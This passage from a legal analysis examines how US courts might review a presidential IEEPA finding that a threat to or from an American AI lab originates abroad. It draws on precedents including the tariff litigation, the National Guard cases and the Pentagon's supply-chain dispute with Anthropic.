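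*Martin v. Mott* (1827) helps the government more. A New York militiaman refused to report for duty in the War of 1812. The statute let the president call out the militia whenever the country was in "imminent danger of invasion", without adding "in his opinion". The Supreme Court still held that the president alone could decide whether the danger existed. A lab would have to distinguish the two statutes by their purpose. An army cannot work if each soldier may demand proof of the danger before obeying. Congress, however, passed IEEPA to restrain presidents in peacetime, and a company can usually obey an order while it sues.

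A 2001 addition to IEEPA lets the government show a judge classified evidence in private when a court reviews a determination under section 1702. Congress evidently expected some lawsuits, but it specified that the provision does not create a right to judicial review. Section 1702 also concerns the use of the powers, not the threat finding.

### Courts that declined to examine an emergency

The government's other main argument is the political question doctrine, under which courts leave some disputes to Congress and the president. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court listed the signs of a political question, including a constitutional provision that gives the issue to another branch, a lack of standards that a judge could apply, and the need for a policy choice that judges should not make. The Court also said that a connection to foreign relations does not by itself prevent courts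 from deciding a case.

Two decisions from the 1980s are the usual authorities for applying the doctrine to emergencies.

In *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), a company and its owners appealed their convictions for exporting laser mirrors to the Soviet Union without a license. The export statute had lapsed in 1976, and President Ford had kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act, relying on emergencies that earlier presidents had never ended. The defendants argued that there was no genuine emergency. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, declined to consider the "essentially political questions" of whether an emergency should begin or continue. But it said it could decide whether the president's actions were within the power Congress had delegated, and it concluded that the export controls were within that power.

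The foreign-source condition was not at issue in *Spawr* because the older act had none. The decision is therefore good authority for leaving the existence of an emergency to the president, but weak authority for letting him decide whether he has met that condition. The second half of the decision helps a challenger, who can argue that the foreign-source condition limits the power Congress delegated.

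*Beacon Products Corp. v. Reagan* (1986) is closer because it involved IEEPA. President Reagan declared an emergency over Nicaragua in May 1985 and imposed a trade embargo. The plaintiffs argued that Nicaragua did not pose the kind of threat the act required. A federal district court in Massachusetts treated that as a political question and upheld the embargo, and an appeals court affirmed the judgment in 1987.

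The foreign-source condition was not in dispute in *Beacon* either. The alleged threat in 1985 was the Nicaraguan government's conduct in its own region, so its source was plainly abroad. The plaintiffs disputed how serious the threat was, which was a question of foreign policy. By contrast, whether an American company's software is a threat from "outside the United States" depends partly on what those words mean, and courts routinely interpret statutes. The government could still argue that the reasoning in *Beacon* covers every part of a threat finding.

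### The trade court's answer

The government raised the political question doctrine again in the tariff litigation. It told the Court of International Trade that judges had no manageable standards for reviewing a president's assessment of a threat and could not review one without making policy themselves. The judges understood this to mean that a court could never question a president's claim to be dealing with an unusual and extraordinary threat.

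The trade court rejected the argument in May 2025, writing that vague words are common in statutes and courts apply them anyway. Under American trade law, for instance, the government may impose extra duties on unfairly cheap imports if an industry is "threatened with material injury". That phrase is imprecise and concerns foreign trade, yet the court regularly decides what it means and whether officials have applied it correctly.

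The judges also said that how much deference a president deserves depends on the statute. In the steel case, Justice Robert Jackson had written that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when he acts against its will. The judges reasoned that if a president could decide for himself that Congress had authorized him, he would always be in the strongest position.

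The judges distinguished IEEPA from the National Emergencies Act, which requires only that the president declare an emergency. They accepted that this declaration might be beyond review, quoting the 1975 decision upholding President Nixon's surcharge, in which the appeals court had refused to examine whether his emergency was genuine. The twelve states in the tariff case had not challenged the declarations as such. But section 1701 of IEEPA sets further conditions, and Congress did not make them depend on what the president "finds" or "determines". *Dalton* therefore did not prevent review, because the president has discretion only after meeting conditions that a court can check.

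The government replied that section 1701 would still matter without judicial review, since the president has a duty to follow it and Congress can use it to judge the emergencies he declares. The judges asked what would happen if he did not. Congress could stop him only by passing another law, probably over his veto, and the judges thought Congress should not have to legislate twice to enforce one limit.

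The government also weakened its position by defending the act with a condition that it said courts could not enforce. The businesses and states had argued that Congress could not constitutionally hand over such broad powers without limits. The government answered that IEEPA had enough limits, including the requirement of an unusual and extraordinary threat.

Most of the trade court's reasoning applies equally to the foreign-source condition. The judges listed a foreign source first among four requirements in section 1701, and only one of the four, the declaration of an emergency, depends on a presidential finding. But the parties did not dispute the source of the threats, and the judges enforced only the "deal with" requirement, which they could do largely from the text of Trump's orders. A dispute about the source could require evidence about foreign spies or hackers, some of it secret,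 which would make the government's claim that judges lack workable standards more persuasive.

The ruling also has limited force as a precedent. The higher courts did not have to decide whether the trade court was right about judicial review of the president's finding, and a district judge hearing an AI lab's case would not have to follow the ruling.

### The arguments put to the Supreme Court

Groups on both sides asked the justices to decide whether courts can review the president's finding. Thirteen former officials from Republican and Democratic administrations, most of whom had worked in military, national security and foreign policy agencies, argued for review in the *Brief of Former Senior Military, National Security, and Foreign Policy Government Officials* (2025). They accepted that presidents need broad powers in an emergency, but argued that the text of IEEPA gives courts manageable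 standards and that deciding whether a president has met them is ordinary statutory interpretation.

The former officials cited two laws in which Congress expressly ruled out judicial review. One covers the list of weapons that need an export license, and the other covers a president's decision to block a foreign investment on security grounds. IEEPA has no similar clause. They also cited *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair*, a 1924 case about rent controls in Washington, D.C., that Congress had justified by a wartime emergency. The Supreme Court held that judges could ask whether the emergency still existed. *Chastleton* helps rebut the claim that courts never examine emergencies, though it concerned local housing rather than a danger from abroad.

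The American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative legal group, argued against review in a 2025 brief. It said emergency decisions are executive judgments that courts are not competent to second-guess. Assessing an international threat, it wrote, requires weighing complicated political conditions, reading classified intelligence and predicting what will happen, and only the executive branch can do all of this. It also argued that the phrase "any unusual and extraordinary threat" shows Congress wanted the president to use his own judgment.

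One of its main precedents was *United States v. George S. Bush & Co.* (1940). President Franklin Roosevelt had raised a duty on Japanese goods after the Tariff Commission, an expert agency, recommended the increase. The Supreme Court refused to examine whether the higher rate was necessary. But the tariff law told the president to act if the new rate was necessary "in his judgment", words that Congress left out of section 1701(a). The case shows that courts will respect a decision Congress gave to the president, but it doesn't show that section 1701(a) gives him this decision.

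The American Center for Law and Justice's argument about judges' competence is more convincing. A judge is badly placed to decide whether a foreign intelligence service will try to steal a model next year. But the argument is much weaker when the parties agree on the facts. For example, a court would not need intelligence reports to decide whether a lab's use of Taiwanese chips gives a threat a foreign source.

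### What the justices decided

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* by six votes to three. It held only that the power to "regulate … importation" in section 1702 does not include the power to impose tariffs. Because the tariffs were unlawful whatever threat the president had found, the justices did not need to decide whether his findings were correct or whether a court could review them. Chief Justice Roberts's remark that a threat must originate "primarily" abroad leaves open who enforces that condition.

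The majority opinion mentions judicial review in one passage, which Roberts wrote for only himself and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett. He wrote that if the government were right, a president would need only a declaration of emergency, "which the Government asserts is unreviewable", to set tariffs, and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain him. Roberts added that emergencies can give a president a pretext for taking over the powers of Congress.

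The three justices took the government's claim about review as given, without disputing it, and used it as a reason to read the tariff power narrowly. They did so in discussing the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of vast economic and political significance. Near the end of the opinion, they also disclaimed any "special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs", which a government lawyer could quote to defend a threat finding.

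Their reasoning could still help an AI lab indirectly. If the government insists that no court may examine a threat finding, judges have a reason to limit strictly what the president may do after making one. A judge unwilling to say that a threat was domestic could instead hold that section 1702 does not allow the president to halt an American company's research.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, reached the same result without the major questions doctrine. She objected that under the government's reading a president could escape the limits in the ordinary tariff laws "by the simple expedient of identifying a foreign threat". She evidently thought a president could easily identify one, but she did not discuss whether a court could reject the president's finding.

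### What the dissenters wrote about the findings

The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, so they had more reason to consider whether President Trump had met the act's conditions, but they discussed this only briefly.

In a footnote, Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, called "insubstantial" the challengers' argument that the tariffs did not deal with an unusual and extraordinary threat. He cited Judge Taranto's dissent in the Federal Circuit and noted that the majority had not addressed the argument. Calling an argument insubstantial is different from saying that a court may not hear it, and he could easily have invoked the political question doctrine if he thought it applied. But the footnote does not discuss whether courts can review the finding, so it is weak evidence of the three justices' views on that question.

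Elsewhere Justice Kavanaugh treated the conditions as real limits. He wrote that IEEPA is "not a blank check" and quoted the foreign-source condition in full when explaining why Congress had not given the president unlimited power. A lab could argue that courts should enforce a limit important enough to help save the act from a constitutional challenge. The government could answer from the same opinion, because Kavanaugh stressed that Congress can restrain a president by refusing him money, and that either chamber can do this alone. He also reported that the executive branch accepted that courts have the final word on whether Congress authorized the tariffs, but only "in justiciable cases". That qualification allows the government to maintain that a threat finding is not justiciable, meaning not suitable for a court to decide.

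In a separate dissent, Justice Thomas wrote that IEEPA gave the president power over foreign commerce "on conditions satisfied here". He did not explain how he concluded they were satisfied. He may have checked them himself or thought the president's declaration was enough.

None of the opinions settles whether a court may reject a president's claim that a threat comes from abroad. The government can cite *Beacon* and argue that the whole finding is political. A lab can cite the trade court and the second half of *Spawr*. Its best chance would be to accept the president's facts and dispute only whether they describe a foreign source.

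## How closely courts examine such findings

A judge who agrees to hear a lab's case must still decide how hard to test the president's claim that a threat is foreign. IEEPA does not set a standard, and the Supreme Court has not supplied one. Decisions about other presidential powers suggest four possible approaches:

- Recital review: the judge checks only that the president made the finding.
- Legal review: the judge decides what the statute means but accepts the president's facts.
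- Good-faith review: the judge also asks whether the president had an honest and plausible basis for those facts.
- Evidence review: the judge weighs the evidence from both sides and may conclude that the president was wrong.

Courts do not use these names, and one decision often mixes two of the approaches.

### Taking the president's word

The Supreme Court came close to recital review in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). Immigration law lets a president suspend the entry of foreigners whenever he "finds" that their entry would be detrimental to American interests. President Trump had restricted travel from several countries, most of them mainly Muslim, after officials reviewed how well foreign governments shared information about travelers. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the finding was the law's only precondition and that Trump had plainly made it. He also doubted that presidents had to explain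 such findings in detail.

Under this approach, almost any IEEPA order would survive. Each of the three original drug-tariff orders had a sentence placing the threat's source "in substantial part outside the United States", and the Federal Circuit quoted that language without testing it. A president could write the same sentence in an order about an accident at an American lab.

A judge who looked only for the statutory phrase might reject the export-control orders of 1994 and 2001, which omitted it but had a fairly convincing foreign source, and uphold a much weaker order that included it. The government would also have trouble extending *Hawaii* to IEEPA, because section 1701(a) does not contain the word "finds", on which Roberts relied.

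### Deciding what the words mean

In *Florsheim Shoe Co. v. United States* (1984), a case about import duties, the Federal Circuit said judges could review whether the president had read the statute correctly, followed its procedures and stayed within his delegated power. They could not review his findings of fact or his motives.

Judges have used this approach against President Trump under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets the government detain and deport citizens of a hostile country. Outside a declared war, the act requires an "invasion or predatory incursion" by a "foreign nation or government". In March 2025, Trump proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was carrying one out at the direction of Venezuela's government. The next month, the Supreme Court said in *Trump v. J.G.G.* that people facing removal could ask a court to interpret the act.

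In May 2025 Fernando Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, accepted the proclamation's account of the gang for the purposes of his ruling. He still ruled against the government because he read "invasion" and "predatory incursion" as requiring an organized armed force, which the proclamation did not describe. He reasoned that the conditions would not limit a president who could both define them and declare that they existed.

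A panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, reached a similar result by two votes to one in September 2025. Judge Andrew Oldham dissented, arguing that the president's declaration was conclusive. The full court set aside the decision later that month and reheard the case in January 2026, so the panel's opinion is not binding precedent. By November 2025, nearly every court to consider the question had rejected Trump's claim of an invasion or incursion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Presidential emergency powers a looming issue at the Supreme Court* (2025).

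The Supreme Court also relied on the meaning of a statute in *Trump v. Illinois*, decided on December 23, 2025. President Trump wanted to send National Guard troops to Chicago, where people were protesting immigration raids. He cited a law that lets a president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States". The government understood "regular forces" to include civilian officers, such as immigration agents. The Court concluded that the words probably meant the regular military. On that reading, the statute would apply only where soldiers could legally enforce the law, and the government had not shown that they could do so in Illinois.

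The ruling was preliminary. It left in place an order blocking the deployment, and three justices dissented. Eight days later Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

Like section 1701(a), the Guard law states a condition without saying that the president must "find" it. In both disputes, judges ruled against the president without deciding whether he had the facts wrong. An AI lab could seek the same kind of ruling by arguing that, even if everything in the order is true, the threat it describes is domestic.

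### Asking for an honest and plausible basis

The Ninth Circuit used good-faith review in *Newsom v. Trump* in June 2025, after President Trump sent the National Guard to Los Angeles. The judges rejected the government's argument that courts could not review his decision, but they asked only whether he had made a "colorable assessment of the facts and law" within a "range of honest judgment". A colorable assessment is one plausible enough to take seriously. The judges let the deployment continue because they thought he had probably met this test, given that protesters had thrown objects at federal officers and damaged federal property.

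Judge Karin Immergut applied the same test in Portland and reached a different result. In October 2025 she temporarily blocked a deployment there because the protests had been small and mostly quiet in the weeks before it. She called Trump's assessment "simply untethered to the facts". A Ninth Circuit panel disagreed, but the full court soon set the panel's order aside. Courts can therefore rule against a president under good-faith review, although judges may disagree about what counts as plausible.

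Judge Taranto's August 2025 dissent in the tariff case best shows how judges might apply a deferential standard to an IEEPA threat finding. The challengers argued that trade deficits could not be an "unusual and extraordinary" threat because the country had run them for decades. Taranto and the three judges who joined him concluded that this argument did not justify ruling for the challengers. They accepted that a longstanding problem could become extraordinary, and relied on the president's written account of the deficit's recent growth and its effects on manufacturing and defense.

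Taranto interpreted the statute himself but did not weigh economists' competing views of the president's figures. His approach therefore falls between legal review and good-faith review. His opinion is weaker authority on the foreign-source condition, because nobody in the case disputed where the threats came from. Deciding whether a deficit is serious enough to be "extraordinary" also takes more judgment than deciding whether an American company's model is a threat from abroad.

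The Supreme Court did not adopt Taranto's analysis, but some justices in the majority may share his caution. At the November 2025 argument, Justice Kagan told the government's lawyer that even if an emergency declaration was reviewable, the Court "would grant considerable deference to the president", according to the Washington Examiner. Her remark is not binding, and it concerned the declaration as a whole.

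### Weighing the evidence

Judges have gone further when they could examine the facts for themselves. In the Chicago case, Judge April Perry compared the government's description of the protests with accounts from state and local officials and found the government's version unreliable. The Seventh Circuit agreed in October 2025 that the facts did not justify the deployment, even after giving the president substantial deference. After a three-day trial, Judge Immergut permanently blocked the Portland deployment in November.

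A lab could cite these rulings as examples of judges rejecting a president's account of a danger. But the comparison is limited because protests take place on American streets, where police officers and reporters can describe what they saw. Evidence that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal a model would usually come from secret sources, and the president would be making a prediction as well as describing an event.

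The Supreme Court has been reluctant to demand firm proof for such predictions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which concerned a ban on helping foreign terrorist groups, it wrote that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before courts give weight to its conclusions. It added that this deference did not mean abandoning judicial review.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

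The closest AI case concerns a military purchasing law. In March 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, treated Anthropic as a security risk under two statutes, and two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about whether it could.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the fall of 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

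Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo.

#### Two laws with different wording

The first statute, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lists similar harmful acts but refers to "any person" instead of an adversary, and uses "otherwise manipulate" instead of otherwise subvert.

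Neither law has IEEPA's requirement of a foreign source. But the word "adversary" raises the related question of whether the government can use a law written mainly with foreign enemies in mind against an American company.

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 act to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The company brought its claims under section 3252 in San Francisco.

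#### The California ruling

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She read section 3252 as covering covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's open refusal to accept a contract term. She wrote that a company does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly.

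Judge Lin did not hold that an adversary must be foreign. She noted that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", and the last phrase could include Americans. An American supplier that secretly planned to sabotage a weapon might therefore qualify as an adversary. She objected that the government had no evidence of such a plan, so Anthropic fell outside the definition "even according maximum deference".

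The government first claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, the government emphasized the risk of hidden flaws in a future version. Judge Lin pointed out that the department tested each new version and decided whether to install it. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

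She also concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. She relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the first Trump administration's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary had said he needed the data to enforce voting rights law, but the evidence showed that he had decided to add the question before looking for a reason. In Anthropic's case, officials prepared the supporting memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the designation, Michael told the company by email that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

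Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that President Trump had exceeded his powers by ordering every agency to stop using its products. Citing *Dalton*, she found that the company had mentioned procurement laws only in passing and had not shown that Trump lacked constitutional authority for the order. A lab challenging an IEEPA order could be more specific by naming the condition in section 1701(a) that the president had failed to meet. Judge Lin separately ruled that several agencies had acted unlawfully by carrying out Trump's order, because it punished Anthropic for its speech and gave the company no chance to respond.

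#### The Washington ruling

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It found that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that Claude posed a risk under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas gave two main reasons. Restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing tasks that government users requested, and a dispute over its use in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

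The majority also decided that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive. It gave "manipulate" and "deny" ordinary dictionary meanings that cover open and honest conduct, so it considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reported. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, added that the majority gave the department more deference because the case involved national security. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the act as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that the majority's reading would make a contractor a security risk merely for enforcing its contract.

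The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement, but the judges also treated the same events differently. Judge Lin noted that the best-known refusals had occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. She also found it undisputed that Anthropic's chief executive had told the department he did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. The D.C. Circuit thought these incidents gave the department sufficient reason to worry. Judge Lin's approach was much closer to evidence review, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed the law and examined the facts deferentially.

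#### Where the litigation stands

The government appealed Judge Lin's preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit in April, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the D.C. Circuit. In August she decided to set aside the section 3252 designation and permanently bar the government from enforcing it, but the exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and by November 20 they had not decided whether to do so. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed decisions that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements described a different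 kind of threat.

#### What a lab could take from the two rulings

The D.C. Circuit's ruling is of limited use in defending an IEEPA order. The 2018 act covers "any person", so the judges did not need to connect Anthropic with a foreign country. A president using IEEPA would have to make that connection. The majority's reliance on dictionaries could help a lab, since the ordinary meaning of "source" is the place where something begins.

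The ruling would help the government more on the facts. If two incidents were enough for a prediction that Claude might fail the military, a court might also accept a prediction of foreign theft on modest evidence. The lab would probably also have fewer documents to work with. Both courts reviewed a decision by a department head, who had to record his reasons in writing, but a president can make a threat finding without compiling a record.

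### Law, fact and secret evidence

Judges have been much more willing to overrule presidents on questions of law than on questions of fact. In an IEEPA case, whether imported chips, Chinese competition or an overseas data center can be the "source" of a threat is a question of law. How likely foreign spies are to steal a model, or how much damage foreign users would do with it, is a question of fact.

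Some disputes combine the two. Suppose officials estimate that foreigners would cause 40 percent of the damage from a model's misuse, while the lab's expert estimates 12 percent. Under legal review, the judge would accept 40 percent and decide only whether that is a "substantial part", which it probably is. Good-faith review would usually lead to the same result unless officials had invented the number. Under evidence review, the judge could prefer the expert's estimate, and 12 percent is probably too little to be a "substantial part".

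The lab may never see the evidence behind the government's estimate. Section 1702(c), which lets the government show judges classified material in private, does not mention threat findings, but the government would probably use the same intelligence to defend both the finding and the order that followed.

Secrecy would make it hard for a court to review the evidence fully. If a judge hears only the government's explanation of an intercepted message, no expert from the lab can argue that the message means something else. In related cases, courts have reduced this problem by requiring the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and let the organization answer it. Judge Lin noted that the D.C. Circuit had recently applied this rule to Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a Chinese military company. An American lab would have at least as strong a claim to this protection, unless officials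 could show why they had to act without warning.

### Which foreign-source theories would survive

The table applies the four approaches to the main theories a president might use against an American lab. It covers only the foreign-source condition, so an order that meets this condition could still fail the "deal with" or foreign-interest requirement. The entries are predictions, since no court appears to have ruled on any of these theories.

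| Claimed foreign source | Recital review | Legal review | Good-faith review | Evidence review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by foreign spies | Survives | Survives | Survives with credible intelligence | Depends on proof that the spies are willing and able |
| Misuse by people abroad | Survives | Survives if the foreign share is substantial | Survives with a plausible estimate of that share | Depends on whose estimate the judge believes |
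| Competition from China | Survives | Doubtful | Probably fails without evidence about the lab's decisions | Probably fails |
| Training in a data center abroad | Survives | Doubtful | Doubtful | Depends on who made the dangerous decisions |
| Foreign chips or money alone | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| An accident inside the lab | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Foreign theft is the safest theory for a president. Its legal basis is strong, and a single credible report of an attempted break-in would probably satisfy good-faith review. Under evidence review, the lab could try to show that the report was mistaken or that its defenses left little serious risk, but few judges would feel confident overruling intelligence officials on either point.

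A finding of foreign misuse is easier to challenge, because outsiders can test some of the government's claims. A lab could test weaker models, as Anthropic did in the Fable 5 dispute, to show that its own model gave foreign hackers little extra help. Those results would probably not matter under good-faith review if experts disagreed, but they could decide the case under evidence review.

The theory based on Chinese competition fails on the strict reading regardless of the facts. On the broad reading, it might survive legal review if the order merely stated that a Chinese release had caused the lab to drop a safety test, but a court reviewing for good faith would require some sign that this had happened.

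A president could help his order pass legal review by writing such details into it. He could say that foreign misuse made up a third of the danger, or that a foreign investor had demanded an early release, and the judge would have to accept the claim. This is the main weakness of legal review, and it gives judges a reason to ask for at least some evidence when a claim seems designed to fit the statute.

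The lab could also argue that the foreign threat was a pretext. *Department of Commerce v. New York* supports that argument against an agency, as Judge Lin's ruling shows, but the case is harder to use against a president. In *Hawaii*, the challengers cited Trump's statements about Muslims as evidence of his real motive. The Court considered the statements but upheld the travel restrictions because a legitimate security purpose could reasonably explain them.

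A lab would therefore do better to challenge the agency that applied the order, and to look for evidence that officials had singled it out. In the case of the June export controls, for example, Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Hegseth had publicly celebrated the action against Anthropic. Neither fact proves a pretext, since officials might have thought Fable's safeguards were unusually weak. But if a president claimed that foreign hackers made a certain kind of model dangerous, a judge could reasonably ask why he had restricted only one of the companies that built such models.

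Courts will most likely review an IEEPA finding for legal error and check only lightly for good faith. The Alien Enemies Act and National Guard cases suggest that judges will interpret the foreign-source condition themselves. Judge Taranto's dissent and the D.C. Circuit's treatment of Anthropic suggest that they will usually accept the government's account of a security risk. Under that standard, a president could rely on well-supported claims of foreign theft or misuse, but not on chips, money or an accident with no foreign cause.

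Even a lab with a strong case might have to obey the order for months. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion while it considered Anthropic's challenge. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during an active conflict. Judge Lin had suspended the other designation two weeks earlier. For a lab in the middle of a training run, the decision on whether to suspend an order during the challenge could matter more than the final ruling.
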